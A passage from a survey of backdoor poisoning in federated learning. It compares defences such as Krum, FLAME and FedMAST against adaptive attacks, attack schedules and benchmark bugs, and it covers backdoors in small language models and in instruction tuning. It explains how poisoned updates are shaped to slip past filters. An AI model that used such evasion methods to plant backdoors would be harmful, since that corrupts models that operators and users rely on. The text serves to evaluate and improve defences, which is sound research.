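The last two columns refer to the number of malicious clients that broke the combination, or to eight malicious clients if the combination held. Fine-tuning alone failed against one malicious client, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 87.5%.

Each defence used alone failed against between one and four malicious clients, while three of the six combinations still worked against eight. This fits the theory, but the theory did not predict which pairs would succeed. Median of means and Krum both belong to the anvil, yet adding fine-tuning made Krum effective and barely helped median of means.

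Fenaux and colleagues describe the three best combinations as undefeated, but this appears to mean only that the attack success rate (ASR) stayed below 50%. The combination with Multi-Metrics still assigned more than a third of triggered images to the attacker's class. The combination with FLAME had an ASR of 13.66%, but its accuracy was about five points lower than FLAME alone and ten points lower than an undefended model.

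They repeated the test with non-IID data, using a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. The three combinations again held with eight malicious clients, with ASRs of 12.63% for FLAME, 19.94% for Krum and 37.89% for Multi-Metrics. Accuracy fell to between 70% and 74%. Used alone, Multi-Metrics became easier to break on the uneven data, taking two malicious clients instead of four, but FLAME became harder to break, taking four instead of two. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the combinations had ASRs of 11.68% to 37.12%.

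The same paper provides some of the best evidence for adaptive testing. Fenaux and colleagues also ran four existing attacks against the combinations, again with eight malicious clients. Multi-Metrics with fine-tuning kept the ASR between 3.1% and 3.8% for all four, but the paper's own attacker reached 35.5% against the same defence. Testing with only the existing attacks would not have revealed this weakness.

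### FedMAST and its purpose-built attacker

FedMAST, published in September 2026, takes the approach of MESAS further. For each update the server calculates 22 quantities, such as its length, its direction relative to the other clients' updates and the share of the change that falls in the final layer. It turns these into three scores:

- how far the client stands out from the rest of the round
- how far it departs from updates that the server accepted in the past
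- whether certain pairs of quantities are unusual when taken together

One of these pairs combines the update's distance from past updates with how much a late layer changed. An attacker who keeps the whole update small but concentrates it in that layer may look normal on the first measure and unusual on the second. FedMAST normally rejects a client when at least two of the three scores are too high. A fourth score, the record of small changes described earlier, can lead to rejection by itself.

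Subramanian and colleagues built the CovertLayers attack specifically to test FedMAST. Their attacker knows how the defence works but cannot see the honest clients' current updates, the thresholds or the server's records. It estimates normal behaviour by training five stand-in models. It then makes its update look more ordinary, even though this weakens the backdoor, and disguises the update less if the backdoor becomes too weak.

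The live test used CIFAR-10. Ten of 100 clients took part in each round, and one of the ten was malicious from round 30 onwards. The ASR and accuracy figures are averages over the last 100 of 200 rounds.

| Defence | ASR | Main-task accuracy | Poisoned updates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 99.76% | 85.72% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 99.77% | 80.33% | 56.17% |
| AlignIns | 98.70% | 82.09% | 42.17% |
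| FLAME | 26.23% | 90.43% | 40.62% |
| FedMAST | 0.95% | 94.77% | 0% |

AlignIns filters out updates that point in unusual directions. Fenaux and colleagues designed an attack against it in 2025 but did not run the attack, so this table adds a measurement missing from their paper, although with a different attacker.

The comparison is not quite even, because only FedMAST faced an attacker designed for it. The other defences faced an attacker designed for FedMAST, which should have favoured them and so makes their results look worse. FLAME's 26.23% is also not an upper limit, since Fenaux and colleagues, using a different model, pushed it to 55.6% with two malicious clients out of 20 and to 98.25% with eight. FedMAST, however, started with records from 50 clean rounds, which spared it a cold start, and it rejected 14.65% of honest updates.

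Subramanian and colleagues leave two kinds of attacker to future work. One optimises directly against the running record of small changes, and the other returns under new identities to escape its own history. Both would target the state that sets FedMAST apart from a filter like Krum.

### When the defence's authors write the attack

Researchers who propose a defence have little reason to look for an attack that defeats it, and they may stop looking after the first attack fails. Krauß, König and colleagues complain that defence papers typically ignore adaptive attackers, use weak adaptation methods or don't describe the methods they use.

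FedMAST's results suggest that CovertLayers was not a demanding attack. Subramanian and colleagues report that the three main scores, each used by itself, flagged between 99.8% and 100% of the updates from CovertLayers, although the attack was supposed to make those scores look normal. The same three scores flagged fewer than 2% of the malicious updates from the existing layer-aligned attack. The fourth score caught 89% of them, and without that score the ASR rose from 1.18% to 24.14%.

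The final results support the same conclusion. FedMAST accepted 3.5% of poisoned updates from one ordinary attack and 7.7% from the layer-aligned one, but none from CovertLayers. An attack designed with knowledge of a defence should do better against it than attacks designed without that knowledge. The informed attacker in *Hammer and Anvil* easily does, but the one in the FedMAST paper does not. The 0.95% figure is therefore good evidence that FedMAST stops CovertLayers, but only modest evidence that it stops informed attackers in general.

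Fenaux and colleagues' tests have a related problem, because they attacked each combination of filter and fine-tuning with the method they had built for the filter and made no separate attempt to get around the fine-tuning. They argue that this was unnecessary because, in their theory, the best attack against a filter uses the largest distance δ that still passes, which is also the hardest to repair. But this assumes that their attack on the filter was the best one and that distance alone decides whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning. Two updates at the same distance could differ in how firmly they plant the backdoor.

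Defenders of adaptive testing can reply that even a mediocre attack is worth running, because if it succeeds, it proves that the defence can fail, no matter who wrote the attack. A failed attack proves much less, but testers can make it more informative by showing that it works without the defence, as Subramanian and colleagues did with the 99.76% under FedAvg. They can also compare it with ordinary attacks and release the code so that others can try, as Subramanian and colleagues have done with theirs. FLAME, Krum and Multi-Metrics have already faced attacks that their designers did not write, in tests by Fenaux and colleagues.

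### Whether full information is too much

The other objection is that the attacker in *Hammer and Anvil* reads all the honest updates before submitting its own. An ordinary client sees only the shared model and its own data, so an attacker would need access to the server or to the other clients' connections to do this. A defence that fails against such an attacker might still be good enough in practice, and an operator who discards it could end up with something slower or less accurate for no benefit.

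Fenaux and colleagues answer that they want to establish a worst case, and a defence that survives it needs no assumptions about what attackers can find out. This is a good reason to value the three combinations that withstood the attack, provided the attack used its information well, but a weaker reason to dismiss the defences that failed.

Some of those failures do not depend on the attacker having full information. The attack on norm clipping uses only the clipping limit, and a single malicious client reached an ASR of 90.5%. Fenaux and colleagues say the attack works at any limit that leaves the model usable. But Sun and colleagues found a limit that stopped one attacker among 30 clients on handwritten digits, so the task and the number of clients probably matter too. Krauß and Dmitrienko's attackers defeated FoolsGold without seeing any honest updates, using models they had trained themselves.

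The attacks on Krum, FLAME and Multi-Metrics do use the honest updates, so the objection is stronger for them. Fenaux and colleagues do not report how much weaker these attacks become when the attacker has to estimate the updates. Running the same attack at each level of the knowledge table would measure the difference. Keeping the honest updates secret would be a useful part of the defence if Krum withstood an attacker working from estimates, but it would offer little protection if the attack worked just as well.

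The number of malicious clients is a separate assumption from what they know about the defence. Eight malicious clients out of 20 is 40%, which would mean four million phones in a deployment of ten million. One dishonest member in a group of 20 hospitals or banks is easier to imagine, and one malicious client in 20 was enough to break Krum, norm clipping and fine-tuning when each was used alone.

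## The case for testing under deployment conditions

Many published tests give the attacker far more than a real federated system would: a large share of the clients, a place in every round and unlimited time to prepare each update. Some researchers argue that such tests are a poor guide to the risk an operator faces. Such a strong attacker can make federated learning look more dangerous than it is, and can make an adequate defence that needs little computation look useless. Conversely, a defence tested only on simple images, spread evenly among the clients, can look much better than it would on real users' data.

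The argument began with the number of phones an attacker would need. In a deployment of the size that Sun and colleagues described in 2019, controlling just 1% of the clients would take at least 100,000 phones. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022) followed this up by testing poisoning attacks with the small numbers of malicious clients an attacker could realistically control. According to the summary in *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025), the attacks did less damage, and simple, low-overhead defences were enough under practical conditions. Each of these papers shares at least one author with the one before it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent groups would be.

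### Fifty defence papers

Khan and colleagues reviewed 50 papers that propose defences against poisoning and found six recurring weaknesses in the tests, which they call pitfalls.

| Pitfall | How common in the 50 papers | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsically robust datasets | About 30% rely on MNIST | Attacks do little damage on easy data, with or without a defence |
| Homogeneous client data | About 50% use IID data | Malicious updates stand out more when honest ones are alike |
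| Slow-converging algorithms | About 40% use FedSGD, in which clients send a single gradient step | Training takes more rounds, so the attacker gets more chances |
| Limited settings | Only 24% test large populations of devices | A defence may need records or storage that are impractical at scale |
| Naive attacks | About 40% use simple attacks, such as swapping labels | Stronger attacks may still succeed |
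| Unfair metrics | Only 4% report results for individual clients | An average can hide clients who are badly affected |

(The abstract says that the 30% used only MNIST. The main text says only that MNIST was the most common choice.)

They then retested trimmed mean, FLDetector and a repair method called FedRecover. The attacks were untargeted, so they were meant to lower accuracy on all inputs rather than plant a backdoor. In most tests the attacker controlled 20% of the clients and knew every honest client's update.

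With trimmed mean, the attack lowered accuracy by less than 1% on MNIST under FedAvg training but by as much as 50% on CIFAR-10. The division of data among clients also mattered. On Fashion-MNIST, lowering the Dirichlet parameter from 0.5 to 0.1 reduced accuracy by two points without an attack (88% to 86%) and by 21 points under attack (80% to 59%). A stronger attack, which searches in each round for the largest change the defence will accept, reduced accuracy further, from 59% to 51%.

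Khan and colleagues found that FLDetector caught every malicious client on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with no false alarms, even after they added noise to the images or labels. On FEMNIST, which has more realistic data, it caught none, which they attribute to the greater differences between the writers' data. They also wrote an attack that keeps each malicious update close to the one FLDetector predicts. Against this attack under FedAvg, FLDetector missed every attacker on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, about two thirds or more on CIFAR-10, and again every attacker on FEMNIST.

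FedRecover works after training, once the server has identified the attackers. It uses a stored record of past updates to estimate how training would have gone without the attackers, and asks clients for fresh updates only occasionally. On MNIST it raised accuracy from 80% after the attack to 91%, one point below the original model. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 it ended 11 and 19 points below the original. In one test, retraining from scratch on honest clients with the same number of fresh updates reached about 80%, while FedRecover reached about 76%.

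Even the MNIST result may be partly due to slow training. FedRecover's original paper reported that the attack cut accuracy from 96% to 81% over 2,000 rounds of FedSGD. With FedAvg, Khan and colleagues reached 98% accuracy in 50 rounds, and the same attack lowered it only to 96%, so there was very little damage to repair.

### What changes with scale

Their largest test used data from 342,477 users of the programming site Stack Overflow to train a small language model, with 50 users in each round. An attacker with 20% of the users did serious damage. With less than 5%, the attack had no effect, although the server had no defence. (The paper later gives the threshold as 2%, which is still about 6,800 accounts.)

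The Stack Overflow test doesn't show that plain averaging is safe from backdoors when fewer than 2% of clients are malicious. Khan and colleagues call targeted attacks much weaker than untargeted ones because they affect only some inputs, but a backdoor can need far fewer malicious clients. Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed only 8 in 80,000, or 0.01%.

At large scale, stateful defences also lack the records they rely on. Khan and colleagues consider FLDetector and FedRecover incompatible with large device populations because each client takes part in only a few rounds. Their Stack Overflow run had 75,000 places (1,500 rounds of 50 users) for 342,477 users, so the average user took part 0.22 times. If users were selected at random, only about one of them would take part the five times that FedMAST requires for its record of small changes.

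### Ideal and practical settings

Chen and colleagues focus more on the attacker. In their view, a realistic attacker controls 1% to 10% of the clients, waits for the server to select them at random, cannot see honest clients' updates and does not enlarge its own updates. They calculate that an attacker would have to control 71 of 100 clients to have at least four malicious clients among the ten selected in nearly every round.

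Their test framework, TFLlib, has 100 clients and selects ten per round. They used it to run six backdoor attacks:

- Replace enlarges malicious updates so that they dominate the average.
- DBA splits the trigger among several clients.
- EdgeCase uses rare inputs as triggers.
- Neurotoxin targets weights that honest training seldom changes.
- A3FL optimises the trigger during training.
- CerP coordinates several attackers so that each one's update looks normal.

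The data were photographs, handwriting, news articles, film reviews, shopping records and hospital discharge records. The experiments on text and tabular data used only the DBA, EdgeCase, Replace and Neurotoxin attacks.

Each attack ran in two settings. In the ideal setting, clients have the same mix of data, equally fast devices and reliable connections. In the practical setting, the mix of classes follows a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter of 0.9, clients with slower devices train for less time, and some updates fail to arrive. FEMNIST stays divided by writer in both settings. The server always uses FedAvg with no defence, so the results measure only how well the attacks work.

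Instead of the ASR after the final round, Chen and colleagues report the average over the last 10% of rounds and how much it varied. In the ideal setting, several attacks came close to the maximum on many datasets. In the practical setting, success depended heavily on the data:

- On the hospital records, EdgeCase still worked consistently, but DBA, Replace and Neurotoxin did much worse.
- On the shopping records, DBA reached a high ASR at one particular share of malicious clients, but main-task accuracy collapsed at the same point. Replace barely worked.
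- On CIFAR-10 and both text datasets, several attacks still had a high ASR.

Adding malicious clients did not always help the attacker, and even successful attacks often fluctuated from round to round. The paper gives no figure for the overall drop in attack success rate, so it is better evidence that attacks become less reliable than of how much earlier tests exaggerated the risk.

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference partly to random participation and the small number of attackers. Their experiment can't establish this, because they define the two settings only by the clients' data, devices and connections. The attackers appear to have been few and randomly selected in both settings. The comparison shows how variation among clients affects attacks, but not how much the attacks in earlier papers benefited from guaranteeing the attacker a place in every round.

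The test setup may also explain why Replace was weak. The attack depends on enlarging the malicious update, which the paper's practical attacker isn't allowed to do, and the paper doesn't specify how much the update was enlarged.

### Errors in published attack code

Some exaggerated results come from mistakes in the software. Dao and colleagues built BackFed as a common test system for attacks and defences, and while doing so they checked the code that earlier researchers had published. They describe several problems:

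- Most attacks added the trigger after the program had rescaled the image for the model. A real attacker has to put it in the original image.
- The code for A3FL let poisoned inputs take values from −2 to 2, although Dao and colleagues say that only values from 0 to 1 are possible. Correcting this made the attack much less effective.
- The code for 3DFed measured the distances between clusters wrongly in its version of the DeepSight defence, which made DeepSight much worse at detecting malicious updates.
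- Neurotoxin used the same dataset to train the backdoor and to test it.

In a newer abstract for BackFed, on the website of the machine-learning conference ICLR, Dao and colleagues say that bugs in the official code of several attacks inflated the attacks' reported performance.

Some of these attacks remain dangerous. In BackFed's CIFAR-10 tests, A3FL reached an ASR of 96.9% under FedAvg. The DeepSight error could also distort research on defences, because comparing a new defence with a faulty copy of an old one makes the new one look better than it should.

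BackFed covers much larger populations than most earlier tests.

| Dataset | Task | Clients | Selected per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Classifying photographs | 100 | 10 |
| MNIST | Recognising digits | 100 | 10 |
| FEMNIST | Recognising handwriting | 3,550 | 30 |
| Sentiment140 | Judging the sentiment of tweets | 660,120 | 50 |
| Reddit | Predicting the next word | 83,293 | 100 |

The attacker controls 10% of the clients and has full control over how they train. These clients can share information with one another. The attacker does not know the aggregation rule or anything about the other clients. The server is honest, can inspect each update individually and has no clean data of its own.

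Ten per cent of the Sentiment140 clients is about 66,000 accounts, so the attacker still controls an implausibly large number of clients in the biggest datasets. Dao and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed population with a fixed share of malicious clients may not represent systems that clients join and leave unpredictably.

### Time limits and running costs

A server can't wait indefinitely for slow clients, so it may set a deadline and ignore late updates. This could stop attacks that need much more computation than honest training. IBA, for example, trains a separate model to generate triggers and keeps going until the local attack success rate reaches a chosen level. In the newer abstract, Dao and colleagues say that most backdoor attacks take so much time and computation that they are vulnerable to such deadlines.

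How well a deadline works depends on the attacker's hardware. Suppose honest clients train for 40 seconds and the server waits 60. An attack that takes twice as long as honest training needs 80 seconds on the same phone and misses the deadline. The same attack needs only 20 seconds on a computer four times as fast. A deadline is therefore most useful against an attacker who has to run the attack on the compromised phones. It also excludes honest people with slow phones, whose data may differ from everyone else's. Researchers who test with a time limit should specify the attacker's hardware, just as they specify what the attacker knows.

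Defences also have drawbacks for an operator, even when nobody is attacking. Dao and colleagues trained models on FEMNIST without an attacker and measured the models' accuracy and how long the server took to merge the updates.

| Aggregation rule | Main-task accuracy | Seconds to merge |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 74.8% | 0.35 |
| Norm clipping | 73.3% | 0.40 |
| Trimmed mean | 70.8% | 0.36 |
| Krum | 68.2% | 0.44 |
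| Median | 54.1% | 0.33 |
| Robust learning rate | 27.9% | 0.37 |
| FoolsGold | 10.2% | 0.58 |

Merging times are short, but some defences reduce accuracy so much that they would be unusable. Robust learning rate and norm clipping stopped the single-round attack on CIFAR-10 equally well, so a test that measured only the attack success rate would not distinguish them. On FEMNIST, however, norm clipping lowers accuracy by 1.5 points, while robust learning rate lowers it by almost 47.

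### When the server cannot see individual updates

BackFed's server can read every update, but secure aggregation would prevent this. In a typical protocol, each pair of clients agrees on a random number. One client adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. If the number is 7.31, a client with an update of 0.05 sends 7.36 and a client with an update of −1.90 sends −9.21. The server can't work out either update from one of these figures alone, but the two add up to −1.85, the sum of the true updates.

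In the ten-client example, the server would learn only that the updates add up to −1.00. It could not tell whether one client had sent −1.90 or all ten had sent −0.10. This rules out Krum, the median, the trimmed mean, FLAME, MESAS and FedMAST. The server could not clip the updates either. It could ask clients to clip their own, but a malicious client has no reason to comply unless the protocol requires a cryptographic proof that the hidden update is short enough. Such a proof takes extra computation.

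Defences that work on the merged model, such as CRFL and BaFFLe, remain possible. The server can also add up the updates in small groups, as in SAFELearning. Suppose the five honest clients with the smallest updates form one group and the other four share a group with the attacker. The group averages are 0.08 and −0.28. The server can reject the second group, but it also discards four of the nine honest updates, a false rejection rate of 44%. Smaller groups would discard fewer honest updates but reveal more about each client.

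Secure aggregation also changes which attacks are realistic. Chen and colleagues exclude enlarged updates because enlargement damages main-task accuracy and because the server could notice it on platforms without secure aggregation, which were more than half of the industrial platforms they examined. The second reason doesn't apply to systems that use secure aggregation, and tests of such systems should include enlarged updates.

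Their list of 14 platforms can be sorted by whether each one offers secure aggregation and a rule designed to withstand malicious updates.

| | Secure aggregation listed | Not listed |
|---|---|---|
| Robust rule listed | IBM FL, Flower | FedScope |
| No robust rule listed | FATE, MindsporeFL, PaddleFL, FedScale, FedML | TFF, FLUTE, PySyft, FedLearner, FedLab, PFLlib |

The robust rules they name are Krum and Bulyan, which builds on Krum. IBM FL and Flower list both Krum and secure aggregation, but an operator would normally have to choose between them. Operators can also add their own defences, so the list doesn't show which defences they use. It does suggest that testing plain averaging is closer to most current systems than testing any filter discussed so far.

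### From small image models to language models

The defence papers that Khan and colleagues reviewed relied on image classification, while many current applications involve text. Dao and colleagues ran two text experiments, one with a small word-prediction model on Reddit posts and one with ALBERT, a compact language model, on tweets. The attackers poisoned all their examples and enlarged their updates over 200 rounds. The attack success rate stayed above 95%, even 200 rounds after the attack ended.

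The fixed-trigger attack on CIFAR-10 reached only 58.2%, but those attackers poisoned 20 of every 64 examples and did not enlarge their updates, so the gap doesn't show that text models are easier to backdoor. The gap is consistent with the results from Chen and colleagues, who count the stronger attacks on news articles and film reviews among the most worrying because they reduced main-task accuracy only slightly.

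ALBERT's accuracy fell by more than 3% when the attack began and then recovered. An operator might notice such a drop by watching accuracy from round to round, but would miss it by checking only the finished model.

There is reasonably good evidence that backdoor attacks carry over from images to text. But neither text experiment included a defence, so they provide no evidence that the defences carry over too. The models were also small, with fewer than 20 million weights, whereas the language models that companies tune to follow instructions often have billions.

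Instruction tuning may also need a different threat model. In the instruction-tuning study described earlier, thinly spread poisoned examples defeated Krum and FreqFed. Such examples need not come from malicious clients, since an honest organisation could collect poisoned text without knowing it. A test that limits the attacker to 1% of the clients would miss this case, even though that limit may be realistic for compromised phones.

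### Averages and rare cases

Critics of deployment testing can object that typical conditions are the wrong ones to test, because attackers look for the exceptions. Three attacks failed on the hospital records, but a hospital is still at risk if EdgeCase works. An operator needs to know how well the most effective attack works on its own data, and an average over attacks doesn't show this.

Averages over rounds can also be misleading. Chen and colleagues treat an unstable ASR as a sign that an attack is less practical, but an operator releases a single version of the model. Suppose the ASR is 90% after one of the last ten rounds and 5% after the other nine. The average is only 13.5%, but an operator who picks one of those ten versions at random has a one in ten chance of releasing a model with a working backdoor.

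Attacks also reduce accuracy more for some clients and classes than for others. When Khan and colleagues attacked trimmed mean on FEMNIST, the shared model's accuracy fell from 82% to 66%, and most clients ended up below 66%. In another test, one CIFAR-10 class had ten times as many training images as each of the others. Accuracy under attack was 48% overall but 27% when averaged over the classes, because accuracy was much higher on the large class than on the rest.

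What counts as practical also depends on who the clients are. In a federation of hospitals or banks, every client usually takes part in every round. One dishonest hospital among 20 makes up 5% of the clients, which is within the range that Chen and colleagues call practical, but it would take part in every round. Selecting clients at random makes a test of a phone network more realistic, but it would understate the risk here.

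Supporters of deployment testing can accept most of this. A tester who limits the attacker to conditions that match the deployed system can still report more than averages, including the most successful of several attacks, the worst-affected clients and the highest ASR in the final rounds. Supporters can also point out that an operator can't judge whether a defence is worth using without an estimate of how likely the worst case is. Using the median on FEMNIST, for example, would lower accuracy by about 20 points even if no attack ever came.

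Finding rare cases by simulation still takes a long time. If a severe outcome occurs in 1% of training runs, a tester needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At 98.5 minutes per run, the average for the undefended runs in the FedMAST paper, that would take about 20 days. It is faster to set up the unlucky situation on purpose, such as a round in which the server selects several malicious clients. The tester can then measure the damage and calculate separately how often the situation would arise.

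## When and how often the attacker takes part

The attack schedule is the pattern of rounds in which malicious clients take part and send poisoned updates. It affects the chance that several malicious clients are in the same round. Papers use very different schedules, and a defence that stops an attack completely under one schedule can fail under another.

### Five schedules

Most tests use one of these:

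- One round: malicious clients poison a single round, usually with enlarged updates. This is the single-shot attack.
- Fixed frequency: one malicious client takes part every nth round, for example every tenth.
- Every round: the tester puts the same malicious clients into every round of the attack window.
- Random selection: the attacker controls a fixed set of clients, and each one sends a poisoned update whenever the server happens to select it during the window.
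- Honest first: malicious clients train honestly for a while and start sending poisoned updates later.

*On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) lists the settings of leading attacks, all of which use either a fixed frequency or a fixed pool of compromised clients. Papers use "multi-shot" both for attackers who take part in every round and for attackers whom the server selects at random, although the number of poisoned updates can differ greatly between the two. Four malicious clients that take part in every round send 1,200 poisoned updates over 300 rounds. If the server instead draws ten of 100 clients at random each round, the same four send about 120.

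Researchers disagree about which schedule is realistic. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls poisoning over many rounds realistic because it needs no privileged access, and considers replacing the model in one go less realistic. *Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024) considers the single-shot attack more pragmatic because a multi-shot attack works only if the server keeps selecting malicious clients. Each view suits a different kind of federation, since a phone that the server selects once can attack only once, while a hospital that takes part in every round can attack in all of them.

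### How often random selection brings attackers in

Suppose the attacker controls ten of 100 clients and the server draws ten clients per round. The probability that exactly k of them are malicious is

P(k) = C(10, k) · C(90, 10 − k) / C(100, 10)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

| Malicious clients in the round | Probability | Expected rounds out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
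| 0 | 33.0% | 99 |
| 1 | 40.8% | 122 |
| 2 | 20.2% | 60 |
| 3 | 5.2% | 16 |
| 4 or more | 0.8% | 2 or 3 |

With an average of one malicious client per round, the attacker sends about as many poisoned updates as in a test with exactly one attacker in every round. But in a third of the rounds the model trains only on honest updates and the backdoor can start to fade, and in 26% of them the server receives two or more poisoned updates. Running Krum with f = 1 would therefore allow for too few attackers in about one round in four, a problem that a test with exactly one attacker per round would never expose.

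How often attackers take part changes quickly with larger rounds and larger pools. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) tests an attack that needs at least two malicious clients in the same round, with 30 of 120 clients drawn at random for each round. When 5% of the clients were malicious, 49.7% of rounds had at least two of them and 4.2% had at least four. When 10% were malicious, the figures rose to 84.0% and 32.9%, so rounds with at least four were almost eight times as common.

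Chen and colleagues use a similar calculation to argue that many attack papers assume too much. They calculate that an attacker needs 71 compromised clients for a 99% chance of having at least four in a round. This figure is slightly too high because it treats the round's ten places as independent draws, although the server cannot draw the same client twice in one round. With this corrected, 69 clients are enough (99.1%) but 68 are not (98.9%). The correction hardly affects their argument, since an attacker who controls 69% of the clients is just as implausible.

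Another of their calculations is more misleading. They put the chance of an attack lasting five rounds at 0.001%, or 0.1 multiplied by itself five times. That is the chance that the server selects one particular client in five given consecutive rounds. An attacker with ten clients needs the server to select only one of them in each round, and the chance of this happening in all five rounds is 13%. On average, the attacker would complete a five-round run after about 19 rounds. Random selection makes it very hard to keep a group of four attackers together, but an attacker with 10% of the clients can easily be present for several rounds in a row.

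An attacker can plant a backdoor even if it takes part very rarely. In the word-prediction experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the server drew 100 of about 80,000 clients per round for 100 rounds, so it would have selected one of the eight malicious clients roughly once in the whole experiment. The average backdoor accuracy of 50% must therefore have depended on very few poisoned rounds, each with an enlarged update.

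### One poisoned round against many

Dao and colleagues tested aggregation rules against the same fixed trigger under two attack schedules. In the multi-shot schedule, the attacker took part whenever it was randomly selected over 300 rounds. In the single-shot schedule, it attacked in one round, with updates enlarged enough to replace the shared model. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR).

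| Aggregation rule | CIFAR-10, multi-shot | CIFAR-10, single-shot | Handwriting, multi-shot | Handwriting, single-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 58.2% | 99.4% | 65.2% | 87.6% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% | 85.6% | 0.5% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 0.0% | 66.9% | 0.5% |
| Median | 59.5% | 49.8% | 26.4% | 0.7% |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
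| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 100.0% | 98.3% | 100.0% |

On CIFAR-10, a tester would recommend Krum and reject the trimmed mean after running only the multi-shot attack, but would do the reverse after running only the single-shot attack.

The trimmed mean discards the extreme values of an enlarged update but keeps most of the values in multi-shot attackers' ordinary-sized updates. In the ten-client example, replacing the malicious −1.90 with 0.06 gives a trimmed mean of 0.096, compared with 0.101 for the nine honest clients alone. The difference is only 0.005, but a multi-shot attacker can repeat it hundreds of times.

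Norm clipping with a limit of 0.20 shrinks the attacker's update from −1.90 to −0.20, which changes the average of ten updates by only −0.02. An attacker who takes part in every round could contribute −0.02 each time, adding up to −6 over 300 rounds if the honest clients did nothing to counteract it.

Krum selects a lone poisoned update only if it is the most central one in its round. Dao and colleagues argue that Krum fails against the single-shot attack because the enlarged poisoned updates are far from the honest ones but close to each other, and Krum tends to select updates with close neighbours.

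This explanation requires several attackers in the same round. With ten updates and f no higher than 3, the limit for Krum's guarantee, Krum adds up the distances to at least five neighbours, so an enlarged update has enough close neighbours only if at least six attackers take part. But six attackers out of ten should also have defeated the trimmed mean, which held the ASR to 0.8%. Fewer attackers would be enough if the server had set f higher, because Krum would then count fewer neighbours.

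Dao and colleagues say that all malicious clients take part in the single poisoned round. On CIFAR-10, that would mean their ten attackers fill all ten places and leave no honest updates for Krum to compare them with, so it is unclear how many attackers actually took part. It is also unclear when they measured the single-shot ASR, because they normally average it over the last 30 rounds of the attack window, and a one-round attack has no such period.

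Krum's failure may also be specific to CIFAR-10, since Krum kept the attack success rate at 0.6% on the handwriting task. *More is Better (Mostly)* (2022), a study of backdoors in models that learn from graphs, left out the single-shot attack, partly on the expectation that defences such as Krum would filter enlarged updates. That expectation held for the handwriting task but not for the CIFAR-10 photographs.

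### Timing and enlargement

The two attacks differ in timing, and only the single-shot attack enlarges its updates. The trimmed mean may succeed against it only because of the enlargement. To separate the effects of timing and enlargement, a tester would need to run both one-round and many-round attacks, each with and without enlargement.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues provide some of the missing comparisons for plain averaging. Poisoning the data for a single round, without enlarging the update, failed to plant a backdoor. Over 100 rounds on CIFAR-10, an attacker with 1% of the clients and enlarged updates did as well as an attacker with 20% of the clients who only poisoned data. The first attacker takes part about once every ten rounds, while the second sends about two poisoned updates every round, so enlarging updates can make up for taking part much less often.

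Tests of intermediate schedules often change other settings along with the schedule. In *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), attackers generally had to take part in at least 200 rounds to reach a high backdoor accuracy. In a "semi-multiple-shot" version, eight attackers stopped after 100 rounds, but they also enlarged their updates by a different amount. Backdoor accuracy was high in some rounds but fluctuated, and main-task accuracy could fall sharply. Because both settings changed, the experiment cannot show how much of this came from the shorter window.

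The server's learning rate also affects the result. Dao and colleagues found that a higher rate made a fixed-trigger backdoor take hold faster under FedAvg and fade faster once the attack stopped. At a rate of 0.1, the backdoor grew slowly but lasted longer. They recommend a rate between 0.4 and 0.6 as a compromise. Two defences tested at different rates may therefore differ in ASR even if they detect or limit poisoned updates equally well.

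### Attackers who need to arrive together

DBA, the attack that splits its trigger among several clients, depends on timing more than most attacks do. In *SoK*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) reviewed 19 studies of backdoors that several clients plant together. They note that every attacker took part in every round of the original multi-shot DBA experiments on images. If the server had picked ten of 100 clients at random each round, four particular clients would have been picked together about once in 18,700 rounds.

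Dao and colleagues tested DBA with random client selection and found it much weaker than an attack in which every malicious client uses the complete trigger. On CIFAR-10 under FedAvg, DBA had an attack success rate of 37.8%, compared with 58.2% for the complete trigger, although both triggers had the same number of pixels. On FEMNIST, the rates were 0.2% and 65.2%. They attribute the gap to timing, because updates trained on different fragments no longer reinforce one another when they arrive in different rounds. When the attackers took part in the same rounds again, DBA's success rate rose and the backdoor lasted longer.

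A weak attack like this can make defences look better than they are. On FEMNIST, the distributed backdoor attack (DBA) had a success rate of at most 0.3% under each of the eight aggregation rules tested. These included FedAvg, which has no backdoor defence, so the test cannot distinguish a good defence from none.

Another reason DBA originally looked so strong, according to Lian and colleagues, is that its designers compared several attackers holding fragments with a single attacker holding the complete trigger. In 875 training runs, Lian's team added a comparison in which several attackers all use the complete trigger. Adding attackers raised the average ASR by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points, depending on the set-up. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the average ASR by −16.5 to +18.5 points when both versions had the same amount of tuning. In one setting with enlarged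 updates, a single attacker who poisoned four times came within 6.1 points of the ASR of four attackers.

The last result suggests that the number of poisoned updates can matter more than how many clients send them. Most of the 19 studies report how many clients the attacker controls but not how many of those clients took part in each round. Lian and colleagues argue that the sequence of malicious updates that reached the server determines how exposed the model was. That sequence can differ greatly between two tests that both have "10% malicious clients".

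### Early and late poisoning

A backdoor lasts longer if the attacker inserts it late in training. In early rounds, honest clients are learning the same common patterns, so their updates point in similar directions and add up to a large change that overwrites the backdoor. Later updates mostly reflect peculiarities of each client's data and largely cancel out, so they overwrite the backdoor much less. For example, early updates of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 average 0.10, while later updates of −0.05, 0.01 and 0.04 average zero.

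Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a word-prediction model for 10,000 rounds. Backdoors planted in the very early rounds faded quickly, but those planted after round 1,000 tended to last. Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, found the same pattern when a single client sent an enlarged update at rounds 100 and 300. On CIFAR-10, backdoor accuracy fell sharply within one round. The drop was smaller on FEMNIST, which they attribute to slower convergence.

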